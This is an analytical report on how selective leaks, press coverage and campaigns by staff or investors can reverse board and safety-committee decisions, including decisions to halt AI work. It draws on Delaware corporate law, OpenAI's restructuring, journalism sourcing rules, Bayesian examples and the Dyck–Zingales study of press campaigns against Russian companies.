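# Leaks and press campaigns to reverse board decisions, and what they mean for people who halt or restrict AI work

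## Who can undo a board's decision, and what counts as a leak

A press campaign against a board decision is a planned series of leaks, interviews, letters and posts meant to reverse something that an organisation's directors have already decided. The reversal can be full, as when a dismissed executive returns, or partial, as when a cancelled product ships with restrictions. Such campaigns matter for artificial intelligence because only a few people have the authority to halt or restrict AI work. These people, whom this report calls overseers, are mostly company directors, members of safety committees and regulators. A campaign can reverse an overseer's decision even after the overseer has won the vote, and whether that is bad depends on whether the decision was a good one.

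### What a board decides, and whom it needs

Much of American company law is Delaware law because so many companies incorporate there. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In practice, boards leave daily business to executives and keep the large decisions, such as who is chief executive, whether to sell the company, and whether to stop a major project. A safety committee can gain real power if the board delegates authority to it. A board can delegate almost all of its authority to a committee, according to a short guide on H2O, a site for free law casebooks.

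Directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care, and some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Within those limits, the board decides. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes deference to directors who act loyally and carefully, which lawyers call the business judgment rule. A lawsuit is therefore usually a poor way to overturn a decision just because someone thinks it was a bad one.

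All of this is legal authority. In practice, a board also depends on people who have no seat on it to carry out its decisions and keep them in force. If it dismisses a chief executive, it needs a competent replacement and a staff willing to work for that person. If it halts a product, it needs engineers who will stop work on it and investors who will keep funding a company with less to sell.

Staff can resign or threaten to resign together. Investors can refuse the next round of money. Customers can sign with a competitor, and a partner that supplies computing power or distribution may have more leverage than any single shareholder. Regulators can open an inquiry or withhold an approval. Many of these people first hear of a board's decision from the news, or from a colleague who has read it, and have to decide quickly what they think of the decision.

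The gap between legal authority and practical power depends a good deal on who can replace the directors. In a listed company, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, shareholders elect the board and can sometimes dismiss a director early. An opponent of a decision can therefore formally challenge the board by winning over enough voters, which is called a proxy fight. These voters are scattered, and most of them know the company mainly through what they read. Some companies slow this process with a staggered board, where only some of the seats come up for election each year.

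In a founder-controlled company, the founder holds most of the votes, often through a special class of stock with extra votes per share. The directors may have the same statutory authority as directors anywhere else, but if they decide against the founder's wishes, the founder can replace them, and the new directors can reverse the decision. Outsiders who oppose something the founder wants cannot outvote the founder, so they have to work through staff, customers or regulators.

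A nonprofit board without shareholders looks, on paper, like the most secure kind. Nobody owns the organisation, the sitting directors often choose their own successors, and the main outside authority is usually a state attorney general, who supervises charities. But when the board comes under attack, it has no owners who can vote to back it, as the shareholders of a listed company can. Its directors have only their own reasons and whatever trust they have built up with staff and partners.

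OpenAI has a nonprofit board that controls a for-profit company. The board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he later got the job back. The episode set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions, including the nonprofit's power to halt the release of a model. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee,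 could have no seat on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Although those legal powers are substantial, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so. His complaint is about practical power, so better legal drafting would not answer it. A committee with formal authority to stop a release also has to be able to use it when the staff, the investors and the largest partner all want the release to go ahead.

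### How reporters handle their sources

A leak is confidential information from a source whom the reporter does not name. Reporters and sources settle the terms between them, and the vocabulary is fairly standard. The Associated Press (2024), the American news agency, defines it like this:

- **On the record:** the reporter may use the information freely and quote the source by name.
- **Background:** the reporter may publish on terms negotiated with the source, who will generally agree to a description of his or her position but not to a name.
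- **Deep background:** the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone.
- **Off the record:** the reporter may not publish the information.

Penenberg (2020) warns in *NYU Journalism Handbook for Students* that five journalists will probably give five different definitions of terms like "off the record". His own definition lets a reporter publish off-the-record information once a second source confirms it. The Associated Press likewise lets its reporters pursue such information with other people. The US State Department's press office holds that reporters may not use it in any way, according to a textbook guide from Oxford University Press. The looser definition is very useful to someone fighting a board decision. If an executive says off the record that one director killed a product, the reporter can ask other people to confirm it.

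Both sides have to agree on any terms first. Under the *Ethics Statement* of The Verge, a technology site, a company cannot put its comments on background just by writing "on background" at the top of an email. The site also refuses to describe a corporate spokesperson as "a source familiar". Talking Biz News reported that The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel, complained that technology companies use background to get their views published without being accountable for them.

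Labels matter because readers judge a claim partly by who seems to be making it. In a notorious example from the Oxford guide, Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, gave classified information to Judith Miller of *The New York Times* and asked her to call him a "former Hill staffer". The label was true, since he had once worked in Congress, but it would have hidden that the White House was defending itself. Miller agreed, though she later said she had planned to renegotiate, and she never wrote the story.

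Serious newsrooms have defences against misleading leaks. The Associated Press uses anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the story, and can't be obtained any other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must learn the source's identity and approve the material, and the agency routinely looks for a second source. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive. Anyone the story shows in a bad light gets a chance to respond. These rules are good at catching falsehoods but much weaker against omission, because a source can satisfy all of them while handing over only part of the record.

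Exclusives and embargoes also affect timing. An exclusive is a story that a source gives to only one outlet. Writing about government secrets in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen notes that reporters fear being scooped and gain professionally from exclusives, so they are inclined to publish any credible disclosure they get. An embargo is an agreement to hold a story until a set time in return for early access. Some organisations also require reporters to speak to no outside sources before the embargo lifts. Reporters call this a "close-hold" embargo, and Penenberg thinks it turns them into stenographers. Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* describes one such deal between the US Food and Drug Administration and a group of reporters, which outsiders discovered only because an editor at *The New York Times* had inserted a sentence about it. A company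 could announce a contested decision this way, and the first day's stories would then include no dissenters.

### Kinds of leak, and the trouble with "authorised"

Stephen Hess, a scholar of government and the press at the Brookings Institution, sorted leaks into six kinds by motive in a 1984 book and repeated the list in *On administration leaks* (Hess, 2017). He was writing about Washington, but the categories apply fairly easily to companies. They could apply, for example, to a firm whose directors are arguing about whether to delay a product.

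| Kind of leak | What the source wants | At the imagined firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego | To feel important | An assistant describes who shouted at whom in the board meeting |
| Goodwill | Credit with a reporter, to spend later | A finance manager with no stake in the delay passes on the date of the next vote |
| Policy | To help or hurt a proposal | A sales executive hands over the forecast of lost revenue |
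| Animus | To settle a grudge | A former colleague supplies an embarrassing email by the director who proposed the delay |
| Trial balloon | To test reactions to a proposal | Someone reveals, before the vote, that the board is considering a full year's delay |
| Whistleblower | To expose a perceived wrong | A test engineer shows a reporter results that managers kept from the board |

Hess argues, in a passage that appears in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, that people who leak a proposal as a trial balloon usually want it to fail, because stirring up opposition to almost anything is easier than building support. An opponent of a safety measure can do this by leaking the measure to the press while it is still a draft and its defenders have not yet agreed on what to say.

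Hess thought ego was the most common motive for leaking, though perhaps not for major leaks, and he stressed that one leak can serve several purposes. Pozen finds that policy leaks are more prominent in former officials' accounts. He adds other types, including leaks by one faction against another and counter-leaks, which respond to an earlier disclosure. He also cites a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. The most common reason they gave was to counter false or misleading information, which may be sincere, though few people would admit in a survey to leaking out of spite.

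Leaks differ in whether they were authorised, as well as in motive. A plant is an unattributed disclosure that an organisation's leaders authorised. In Pozen's account of the US government, the president or close advisers make or direct the plant. A corporate example would be a chief executive having an aide tell a reporter, without attribution, that a departing director "was never really engaged".

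Pozen argues that most disclosures fall somewhere between the plant and the unauthorised leak, and he coined the word "pleak" for them. He places a disclosure on this range using three factors: how close the source is to the president, how well the disclosure serves the president's aims, and how likely the president would have been to approve of this person making it in this way. The corporate equivalent of a pleaker is a division head who regularly talks to reporters and has never been told to stop.

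Pozen studied national security secrets, drawing on roughly two dozen interviews, and says only that some of his arguments may apply to other institutions. One of them applies badly to a control fight, meaning a dispute over who runs an organisation or sits on its board. His scheme needs a single person at the top whose wishes settle what counts as authorised, and a control fight has no such person. If the directors vote to dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive's communications staff then brief reporters against the vote, the chief executive would consider the briefing authorised, and so a plant, while the directors would consider it a leak. Section 141(a) gives the directors the better claim to decide what is authorised, but the communications staff may well follow the chief executive's instructions instead.

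Readers can seldom tell whether a leak was authorized, because a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter" fits a lone dissenter and an official briefing equally well. Leading national security reporters told Pozen that they, too, often do not know how much permission a source has. Pozen argues that leaders tolerate leaks partly because, if nobody else leaked, everyone would assume that each unattributed story came from the top. Sagar (2013), in a reply, puts more weight on the legal, technological and political obstacles to stopping leaks.

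### Why a safety halt is an easy target

A safety-motivated decision is one that its makers took mainly to prevent harm, even if the danger was imaginary or would have been better handled in some other way. Outsiders will find this definition hard to apply, since people fighting for control have an incentive to describe their own side as the safe one, and their opponents have an incentive to deny it.

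Now suppose that a safety committee delays a new AI model by six months. The costs arrive on the first morning and they fall on particular people. A team has lost its launch, a customer has to rewrite a contract, and employees who were hoping to sell some of their shares wonder what those shares are worth. A reporter can phone any of them. Nobody can phone the person whom the model would have hurt. (After an accident things are different, because then the victims have names too.)

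Waiting does not help much either. If the halt works, six months without an accident are almost certain whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so by Bayes' rule they should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. This hurts good overseers, but it also protects bad ones, who can halt projects needlessly and keep taking credit for preventing disasters that were never coming. Colleagues who suspect an overseer of this are not being unreasonable.

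The evidence the committee had when it decided, such as test results or a security flaw, could change the estimate. Much of that evidence is confidential, sometimes for very good reasons, because attackers would learn where to look if a flaw were published. The revenue forecast is confidential too, but a source can leak it without endangering anyone, and any reader will understand it.

A source who wants the delay undone can therefore give a reporter the forecast, the lost launch date and the margin of the vote, but withhold the test results. In a selective leak like this, the source shares only the facts that help one side, and all of them may be accurate. The reporter rightly asks the committee for a response, but the committee has promised to keep the results confidential and declines to comment.

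## How a selective leak changes what readers believe

A news story based on a selective leak can be true in every line and still leave readers with a less accurate picture than they had before, even if everyone at the newspaper is honest.

### What the source and the reporter trade

The source wants a particular version in print early, without being named, and the reporter wants a story that nobody else has. In *Why a Strong Economy Needs a Strong Press*, a lecture published by Chicago Booth, the economist Luigi Zingales says investigative work can bring a journalist recognition, the prestige of a scoop and perhaps a prize. The newspaper gains less, because competitors can legally copy the substance, and the outlet that paid for the investigation may get no extra readers. A source who has already done the research spares the editor much of that expense.

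Zingales and his fellow economist Alexander Dyck also described an exchange in which journalists receive private information and put a positive spin on the company's news. The description comes from a summary by Paul Maidment, then editor of Forbes.com, quoted in Talking Biz News (2006). Dyck and Zingales thought this exchange distorted business news more than pressure from owners or advertisers did. Nobody has to propose it aloud, because a reporter who writes a harsh piece notices that the company's executives have stopped returning calls but still talk to a competing reporter.

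For *Meet the Press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists. According to Talking Biz News, almost 80% said that exclusive content was very important to their job performance, and more than 60% were very likely to have private calls with a company's management when working on an article. Only about 22% said they were very likely to lose access after an unfavourable article, and the journalists also said that negative articles have more impact than others. A leak that embarrasses a chief executive can be worth more to a reporter than the executive's goodwill.

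Reporters' close contacts seem to make their coverage both more slanted and more informative. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) examined newspaper coverage of mergers from 1997 to 2016. Journalists with ties to an acquiring company's managers, such as a shared school or a past working relationship, used fewer negative words about the company, quoted its executives more and used less accurate language. But *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015) found that, among 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles, those by experienced and reputable reporters were the most informative about future earnings. Such reporters tend to have good contacts.

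In a fight over control, the bargain between reporters and sources favours sources who will still be useful next year. A chief executive's communications staff may talk to reporters every week, while a director on the safety committee may never have spoken to one and will have little to offer after leaving the board.

An experienced source can also control the pace of coverage. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, describe how the Hermitage Fund used the foreign press against Russian companies that it accused of cheating their shareholders. For its campaign over the gas company Gazprom, the fund built a 41-page slide presentation that included sources, and the resulting newspaper stories clearly overlapped with it. The fund's head, Bill Browder, said that he used to give one reporter the whole story, but the reporter would either want to check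 every bit of it and get the other side's view or drop it as too complicated. So he began handing over one small piece at a time and telling the reporter that somebody else would get it in three days if nothing appeared.

Browder had documents and, according to the researchers, serious abuses to expose. But the same deadline also works for a source with a much weaker case, because it leaves reporters less time to find a second source and get a proper reply, the checks that newsrooms such as the Associated Press rely on.

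### The first story and its copies

Later reporters start from the first story. If it describes a split board and a delay that will cost $200 million, they ask about the split and the money. They don't ask about the test results, because nobody outside the company knows they exist. When the committee explains its decision, the press presents the explanation as a reply to an accusation.

Articles that repeat a leak can also look like independent confirmation of it. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, collected newspaper rumours about company mergers and traced each one to the article that first reported it. The 501 rumours produced 2,142 articles, about four each, and journalists who repeated a rumour typically cited an earlier newspaper article. Suppose that an article about a board is twice as likely to appear if the board was wrong as if it was right. A reader who gave the board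 a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 33% after reading the article. A reader who mistakes four copies of it for four independent discoveries would double the odds against the board four times, to 16 to 1, leaving it about a 6% chance of being right.

Repetition affects investors even when the news is old. After an earlier study with Sosyura of more than 500 mergers, Ahern told The University Record that widely publicized stale news can dramatically raise short-term returns.

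Corrections probably get less space than accusations. Browder said his fund had taken part in 32 lawsuits and lost 31, and that the press printed 50 words when a suit began for every word it printed when a court dismissed it. That ratio is closer to a boast than a measurement, and Dyck and colleagues warn that hedge funds have an interest in self-promotion. It is still plausible that accusations get more coverage, since few editors will lead with a dismissal that comes months later.

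A report can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, and ten will leave over the delay whatever happens. Another thirty would leave only if they expected at least thirty colleagues to go, because they don't want to be left on a depleted team. Without press coverage, the firm loses ten people. Now suppose a source tells a reporter that forty are about to resign. The thirty believe the report and start answering recruiters. A month later, forty people have resigned and the source looks well informed, although the prediction was false when the source made it.

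(Some forecasts defeat themselves instead. A board that reads about forty resignations may offer its engineers better terms in time to keep them.)

### Three documents out of ten

How much should a selective leak change a careful reader's beliefs? Suppose a board halts a product, and a reader who knows nothing else thinks there is a 50% chance the decision was justified. The company has ten documents on the decision. Each has a 30% chance of making the board look bad if the decision was justified, since people send angry emails about good decisions too, and a 60% chance if it was not. A source who opposes the halt gives a reporter three of the documents, all of which make the board look bad.

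By Bayes' rule, the reader should compare how probable this evidence is if the decision was justified with how probable it is if the decision was not. If the reader starts out 50% confident that the decision was justified, their new confidence is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The result depends on what the reader takes the evidence to be.

| What the reader thinks the evidence is | Probability if justified | Probability if not | New belief that the decision was justified |
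| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three documents drawn at random, all bad | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.216) = 11% |
| At least three bad documents among ten | 1 − 0.383 = 0.617 | 1 − 0.012 = 0.988 | 0.617 ÷ (0.617 + 0.988) = 38% |
| Exactly four bad documents among ten | 210 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶ = 0.200 | 210 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶ = 0.111 | 0.200 ÷ (0.200 + 0.111) = 64% |

If a reader treats the three documents as a random sample, their confidence that the decision was justified falls to about 11%. But the source chose the documents and could have found three bad ones in any file that held at least three, so the leak shows only that this file did. If the decision was justified, the chances that the file held zero, one or two bad documents are 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, which sum to 0.383 before rounding. The chance that it held at least three is therefore 0.617, compared with 0.988 if the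 decision was not justified. Because these two chances are fairly close, the confidence of a reader who knows how the source chose the documents falls only to about 38%.

If someone instead publishes all ten documents, and four look bad, the reader's confidence that the decision was justified rises to about 64%. This is because a justified decision would produce three bad documents on average and an unjustified one six, and four is nearer to three. (The 210 in the table is the number of ways to choose which four are bad. It appears in both calculations, so it doesn't affect the result.) The same file can therefore leave a reader at 11% or 64%, depending on which documents are published, without anyone forging or misquoting anything.

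The effect depends heavily on how many documents the source chose from. If the source had picked the three documents from twenty, the careful reader's confidence would fall only to 49%, because nearly any file of twenty contains three that look bad. A real dispute may generate thousands of messages, and an unnamed source rarely mentions how many were unremarkable.

A counter-leak helps the board less than it might hope, because most files contain three good documents as well as three bad ones. If the board's allies pick out three documents that look good, the reader learns that between three and seven of the ten look bad. The probability of that is 0.616 if the board was right and 0.820 if it was wrong. These probabilities put the reader's belief that the board was right at only 43%, up from 38% before the counter-leak.

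Two simplifications in the example affect its figures. It treats the documents as independent, but several emails about one bad meeting add little to the first. It also treats them as equally strong evidence, but a memo that orders staff to falsify a test would be very unlikely to appear in the files of a well-run board. One such memo could settle the question, however carefully the source had picked it. A whistleblower's leak can therefore deserve belief even when it is highly selective.

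Readers can also overcorrect. Someone who dismisses the leak as a smear keeps their estimate at 50% when the evidence supports 38%. *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that stock market investors who suspect political slant dismiss unbiased reports. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows, in a model of firms and political campaigns, that selective disclosure can benefit the receivers as well as the sender. In the model, the outcome depends partly on whether the receivers are wary.

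Directors, like newspaper readers, rely on information that others have selected. Zingales, who has sat on the boards of two large companies, says directors see only a small set of information, "precooked" by the corporate apparatus. He found newspaper reports useful because they let a director ask management an informed question. Even a selective leak may correct a board's picture of events by supplying information that executives left out of its papers.

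### When silence looks like guilt

If the committee does not publish the other seven documents, readers will draw conclusions from that too, and economists have a precise argument for why readers should. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes.

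A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, because buyers will then pay the most. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then has a reason to speak, to avoid being lumped in with those who have fewer, and so does a seller with 98, and so on until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking. Partial disclosure fails in the same way. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman, whose customers expect that any information he withholds is unfavourable to the product.

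The result holds only if whatever the seller says is true and buyers can check it. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) add that disclosure must cost nothing and that the market must know the manager always has the information.

A board that is silent for legal reasons does not meet the condition about cost. It may have signed a confidentiality agreement with a partner, be facing a lawsuit, or hold personal information about an employee. Publishing could then lead to a court judgment against it, and could separately reveal a security flaw.

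Suppose that a justified board always has good evidence but legal duties prevent it from speaking in four cases out of five, while an unjustified board has no good evidence and always stays silent. Silence then has probability 0.8 if the decision was justified and 1 if it was not. A reader who initially gave the decision a 50% chance of being justified should lower that to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, when the board stays silent. A reader who applies Grossman's argument as if its conditions held would lower it to zero.

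Boards can abuse this. If real legal obstacles arise in only one case out of five, silence should lower the reader's estimate to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%, but a board with nothing to show would want readers to believe the higher figure. The board's past conduct can help readers judge its explanation to some extent. A board that has often discussed confidential tests when the results were flattering has a weak claim that it cannot discuss them now.

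Even without any legal duty, the evidence may be too hard to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient years of medicine to convey his contribution to the study of ulcers. When quality is too hard to describe, Grossman proposes a warranty instead. A carmaker that cannot explain how well it built a car can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A safety committee cannot make an equivalent promise, because once it halts a model, nobody can observe whether the model would have failed.

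Sometimes the board does not yet know whether an accusation is true, for example when a reporter calls on the day it appears. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a manager who may or may not have information and must decide whether to disclose it without knowing what the outside news, which may be fake, will report. The model has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule for when to speak, which makes silence still harder to interpret.

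The argument for reading silence as bad news may apply better to the leaker than to the board, because the leaker has seen the file and has already decided to ignore its confidentiality. If the leaker could have handed over a fourth bad document just as easily, a reader could infer that there was no fourth and that the other seven are all good. The probability of exactly three bad documents is 0.267 if the decision was justified and 0.042 if it was not, so the reader's confidence that it was justified should rise to 86%.

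That also goes too far, because sources hold material back for other reasons, such as to save it for the next week, as Browder did, or to avoid being identified. In the example, the source did have a fourth bad document. But readers commonly ask what the board is hiding, and they could ask the same of the source.

### How often leaked business news comes true

Merger rumours are convenient for measuring accuracy because readers can check whether a takeover bid followed. Ahern and Sosyura started with a database search of the 33 largest American newspapers for 2000 to 2011 and identified 501 rumours about 354 target companies. They counted a rumour as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the target within a year, whether or not the deal went through.

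By that measure, 167 rumours, or 33.3%, came true. A bid followed within six months for 27.5% of the rumours and within one month for 15.8%. The article named the right bidder in 15% of cases, and in 8.4% it named the right bidder and a bid followed within a month. The rumours were still informative, since an ordinary company's chance of receiving a bid in a given year is far below a third.

About 92% of the takeover rumours came from anonymous sources. In 46% of cases, readers saw that the target company had declined to comment, usually on a bid that never came. In another 38%, the article did not mention any attempt to contact the target.

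Rumours were more likely to come true if the article reporting them gave a specific price, discussed possible bidders or described talks at an advanced stage, and less likely if it relied on words such as "maybe" and "appears". Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the target's industry. Rumours about large, well-known companies were less accurate, which the researchers attribute to newspapers' willingness to run weaker stories about firms that interest many readers. If the same holds for other kinds of news, readers should be especially careful with stories about famous AI companies.

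Investors could tell accurate rumours from false ones to some extent. On the day of publication, the target's share price rose by nearly 7% more than the market if the rumour later proved accurate and by 3% if it did not. But overall, investors believed the rumours too readily. The average target lost 1.4% over the next ten days, and the targets of false rumours eventually lost their whole gain.

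Social media appears to make this worse. Susan Shu and co-authors studied how people shared merger rumours on Twitter, according to Boston College's *Professor Susan Shu*. Heavily tweeted rumours were no more likely to come true, but they moved share prices more for a while, as if investors treated the number of tweets as evidence of a deal.

These figures are a poor guide to boardroom leaks, which may well be more accurate. About half of the merger rumours were at the speculation stage, whereas a person who leaks a board's vote may have been in the room. The merger figures also mix accuracy with influence, because a report that prompts a company to bid counts as accurate, and one that scares a bidder away counts as false even if the talks were real. Ahern and Sosyura acknowledge the problem of real talks that fail, and found that the features that predicted accuracy were unrelated to how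 often negotiations collapse.

A bigger difficulty is that leaks about a board mostly concern the past, such as why the directors voted as they did or whether they had read the test results. No later announcement settles these questions the way a bid settles a merger rumour. A measure of accuracy would also miss what was left out, since all three leaked documents in the example are genuine.

Share prices also correct after investors overreact to a rumour, while board disputes have no similar mechanism. Investors who overpay for a rumoured takeover target lose money, and the price drifts back within weeks. In that time, an engineer who resigned because of the first story about a board dispute may already have started another job.

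## How press coverage gets decisions reversed

A leak can change thousands of readers' minds without reversing a board's decision. That happens only if someone with the power to reverse the decision finds the drawbacks of keeping it too great. Dyck and colleagues, who documented the Hermitage Fund's press campaigns, expressed this idea as an inequality and tested it on Russian companies.

### What coverage adds to the cost of a decision

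The inequality adapts an economic model of crime by Gary Becker, in which people compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they expect. Here a manager is considering a decision that would benefit her personally but might damage her reputation and bring a legal penalty. She is deterred if and only if

B < Σ (pᵢ × RCᵢ) + π × P

Σ means she adds up the reputational cost across every group whose opinion matters to her, such as investors, employees and friends. The subscript i stands for any one of those groups.

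| Symbol | Meaning | How the press can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | The private benefit she expects from the decision | It has no effect on B in the model |
| pᵢ | The probability that group i hears the news and believes it | It carries the story to more of the group, in a newspaper they trust |
| RCᵢ | The reputational cost: what she loses if group i thinks worse of her | It describes the decision as shameful rather than routine |
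| π | The probability that someone enforces a penalty | It makes a regulator or politician who does nothing look negligent |
| P | The size of the penalty | It hardens the mood of jurors, or of officials who have discretion |

Richard Grasso's dismissal as chairman of the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 shows several of these changes at once. All the exchange's directors had voted for his very large pay package. The press exposed it to a wide audience (a higher p), and even the most pro-business newspapers condemned it (a higher RC). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, began questioning the board after *The Wall Street Journal* published the news (a higher π). According to Chicago Booth, the outcry forced the same directors to fire him.

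The manager can only estimate these costs before a decision, and she is most likely to reverse it if the actual costs turn out to be higher than she expected. If she foresees a damaging campaign, she may never make the decision, so there will be no reversal to count. A director who has watched a colleague go through such a campaign might likewise decide not to propose a halt.

Bad coverage also hurts a company more when it is about to raise a lot of money, because it needs a good reputation then. Dyck and colleagues concluded that coverage works only when the behaviour violates widely accepted norms, and Zingales says the same in a summary of the Russian research. This suggests that opponents of an AI halt would do well to make the dispute about the directors' honesty, since people disagree about how dangerous a model is but nearly everyone disapproves of lying to employees.

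### Ninety-eight disputes in Russia

Russia around 2000 was a convenient place to test the model because abuses of shareholders were common and conspicuous, and the courts were easy to corrupt. Managers there also had little experience with a hostile foreign press, so they were likely to underestimate it.

Dyck and colleagues took their cases from a weekly bulletin in which Troika Dialog, a Russian investment bank, listed company actions that might harm outside investors. They started with 480 entries from December 1998 to July 2002 and removed repeats, minor matters, unclear cases and government actions, which left 98 alleged violations.

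Many of these were dilutions, in which a company issues cheap new shares to insiders, shrinking everyone else's stake. If outside shareholders own 10% of a company and the insiders double the number of shares by issuing new ones to themselves, the outsiders' stake falls to 5%. In 1999, the oil company Tomskneft got a dilutive share issue approved by announcing, on the day of the shareholder meeting, that it had moved the meeting to a place too far away for shareholders to reach in time to vote.

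The researchers then read a year of news about each dispute to see how it ended. In 70 cases the decision went through unchanged. In 17 the shareholders got partial redress, and in 11 they got full redress, which could mean a cancelled decision, much better terms or a reform that made a repeat unlikely.

They also counted articles in the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* from one month before each event to two months after it. Those newspapers covered 17 of the 98 violations. Some redress followed in 10 of the 17, or 59%, compared with 18 of the other 81, or 22%.

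Companies that received coverage might differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for each company's size and industry, its foreign owners and lenders, and the type and severity of the violation. After these adjustments, one additional article was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the probability of full redress. Also adjusting for how often the two newspapers had written about the company in early 1998 made little difference.

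Coverage in Russian newspapers had no measurable effect. One of them, *Vedomosti*, was a joint venture of the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, so it presumably had similar credibility, but it was published in Russian and reached only Russian readers. The estimate for *Vedomosti* is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval is about half the central estimate for the two foreign newspapers. The researchers infer that the foreign coverage was effective because foreigners read it. Russian companies wanted foreign capital, and their owners wanted invitations to Davos and seats on the boards of Western museums.

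This finding suggests that one article read by the company's next investor may do more to reverse a board's decision than a hundred read only by people with no influence over its directors.

### Who gave way, and why

The researchers sorted the 28 reversals by the main force behind each. Half came through the state, with regulators or courts settling ten and politicians settling four. In another eight, the company yielded to significant existing opposition, and in the last six it seems simply to have changed its mind.

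The press can't be credited with all 28, because 18 of them had no coverage in either foreign newspaper. The researchers' tables attribute six of the other ten to regulators, courts or politicians, though ten is a very small group.

Press coverage can push an official to act, and it can also protect one who already wants to. Dmitri Vasiliev, Russia's securities regulator, blocked one share dilution after Hermitage had turned it into a scandal. Browder said Vasiliev had several times asked the fund to raise particular points in the press, because he could respond to a scandal but could not be seen to start one.

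An official may intervene for reasons that have little to do with the dispute. When Western newspapers criticised the electricity company UES, Vladimir Putin used the occasion to reduce the power of its chairman, Anatoly Chubais, a political rival. The researchers think that without the coverage, Putin might have hesitated for fear of how the move would look in the West. The company radically altered its reorganisation plan, which benefited minority shareholders, though protecting their interests was probably not Putin's motive.

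### Did the coverage cause the reversals?

The gap between 59% and 22% is large, but it rests on 17 covered cases. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 to 62 percentage points. That interval may be too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent and two of the ten covered reversals were at one company, Gazprom.

The estimate of 5 points per article is less reliable than it looks. Only three of the 17 violations with press coverage ended in full redress, two at Gazprom and one at Tomskneft. That is 18%, compared with 10% of the violations without coverage. The estimate therefore depends heavily on cases of partial redress, because the statistical model counts partial redress as a step between none and full.

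It is also hard to tell whether coverage causes reversals, because an outrageous abuse that attracts reporters would attract regulators and lawsuits even without press coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers used an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the amount of coverage. Their instrument was the share of Hermitage's portfolio invested in each company at the end of 1998, before most of the violations. The fund lobbied reporters only about companies it had invested in. Zingales told Chicago Booth that because Browder had not chosen his first portfolio with press campaigns in mind, it was "pretty close to a random sample of companies".

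In 1998, for example, the oil group Sidanco and the Moscow telephone company MGTS both tried to dilute their shareholders. Hermitage had a significant stake in Sidanco but none in MGTS. Sidanco's plan drew 14 articles in credible international publications and was reversed, while MGTS's drew three and went through.

Using the instrument roughly doubled the estimated effect of coverage. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in coverage moved the outcome by about half a step on a scale from 0 (no redress) to 2 (full redress). The 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a full step.

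This instrument has trouble with both of the conditions an instrument must satisfy. First, it must have a strong effect on coverage. A common test divides the estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result, and statisticians usually want at least 10. The figures from Dyck and colleagues give (11.34 ÷ 5.49)², or about 4.3, which is low enough to make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Second, the instrument must affect outcomes only through coverage. Hermitage's largest holdings included Gazprom and UES, two of the most famous companies in Russia, so the instrument partly separates very large firms from small ones, even though the researchers adjusted for size and fame.

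The second condition is that Hermitage's stake affected outcomes only through the press. But the fund also sued, lobbied officials and persuaded other shareholders to join it in demanding an audit of Gazprom. It owned shares in the titanium producer AVISMA and won lawsuits over it in Ireland and the Isle of Man, and the dispute ended with redress through a settlement. Foreign coverage played no visible part in that outcome, as neither foreign newspaper published an article about the dispute in the period that the researchers counted.

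The fund lost most of its cases in Russian courts, so lawsuits alone probably cannot explain its record there. It is also hard to believe that Gazprom's board would have restricted transfers of the company's assets in late 2000 if the foreign press had ignored them. The study makes it likely that coverage sometimes causes reversals, but it gives little evidence of how often.

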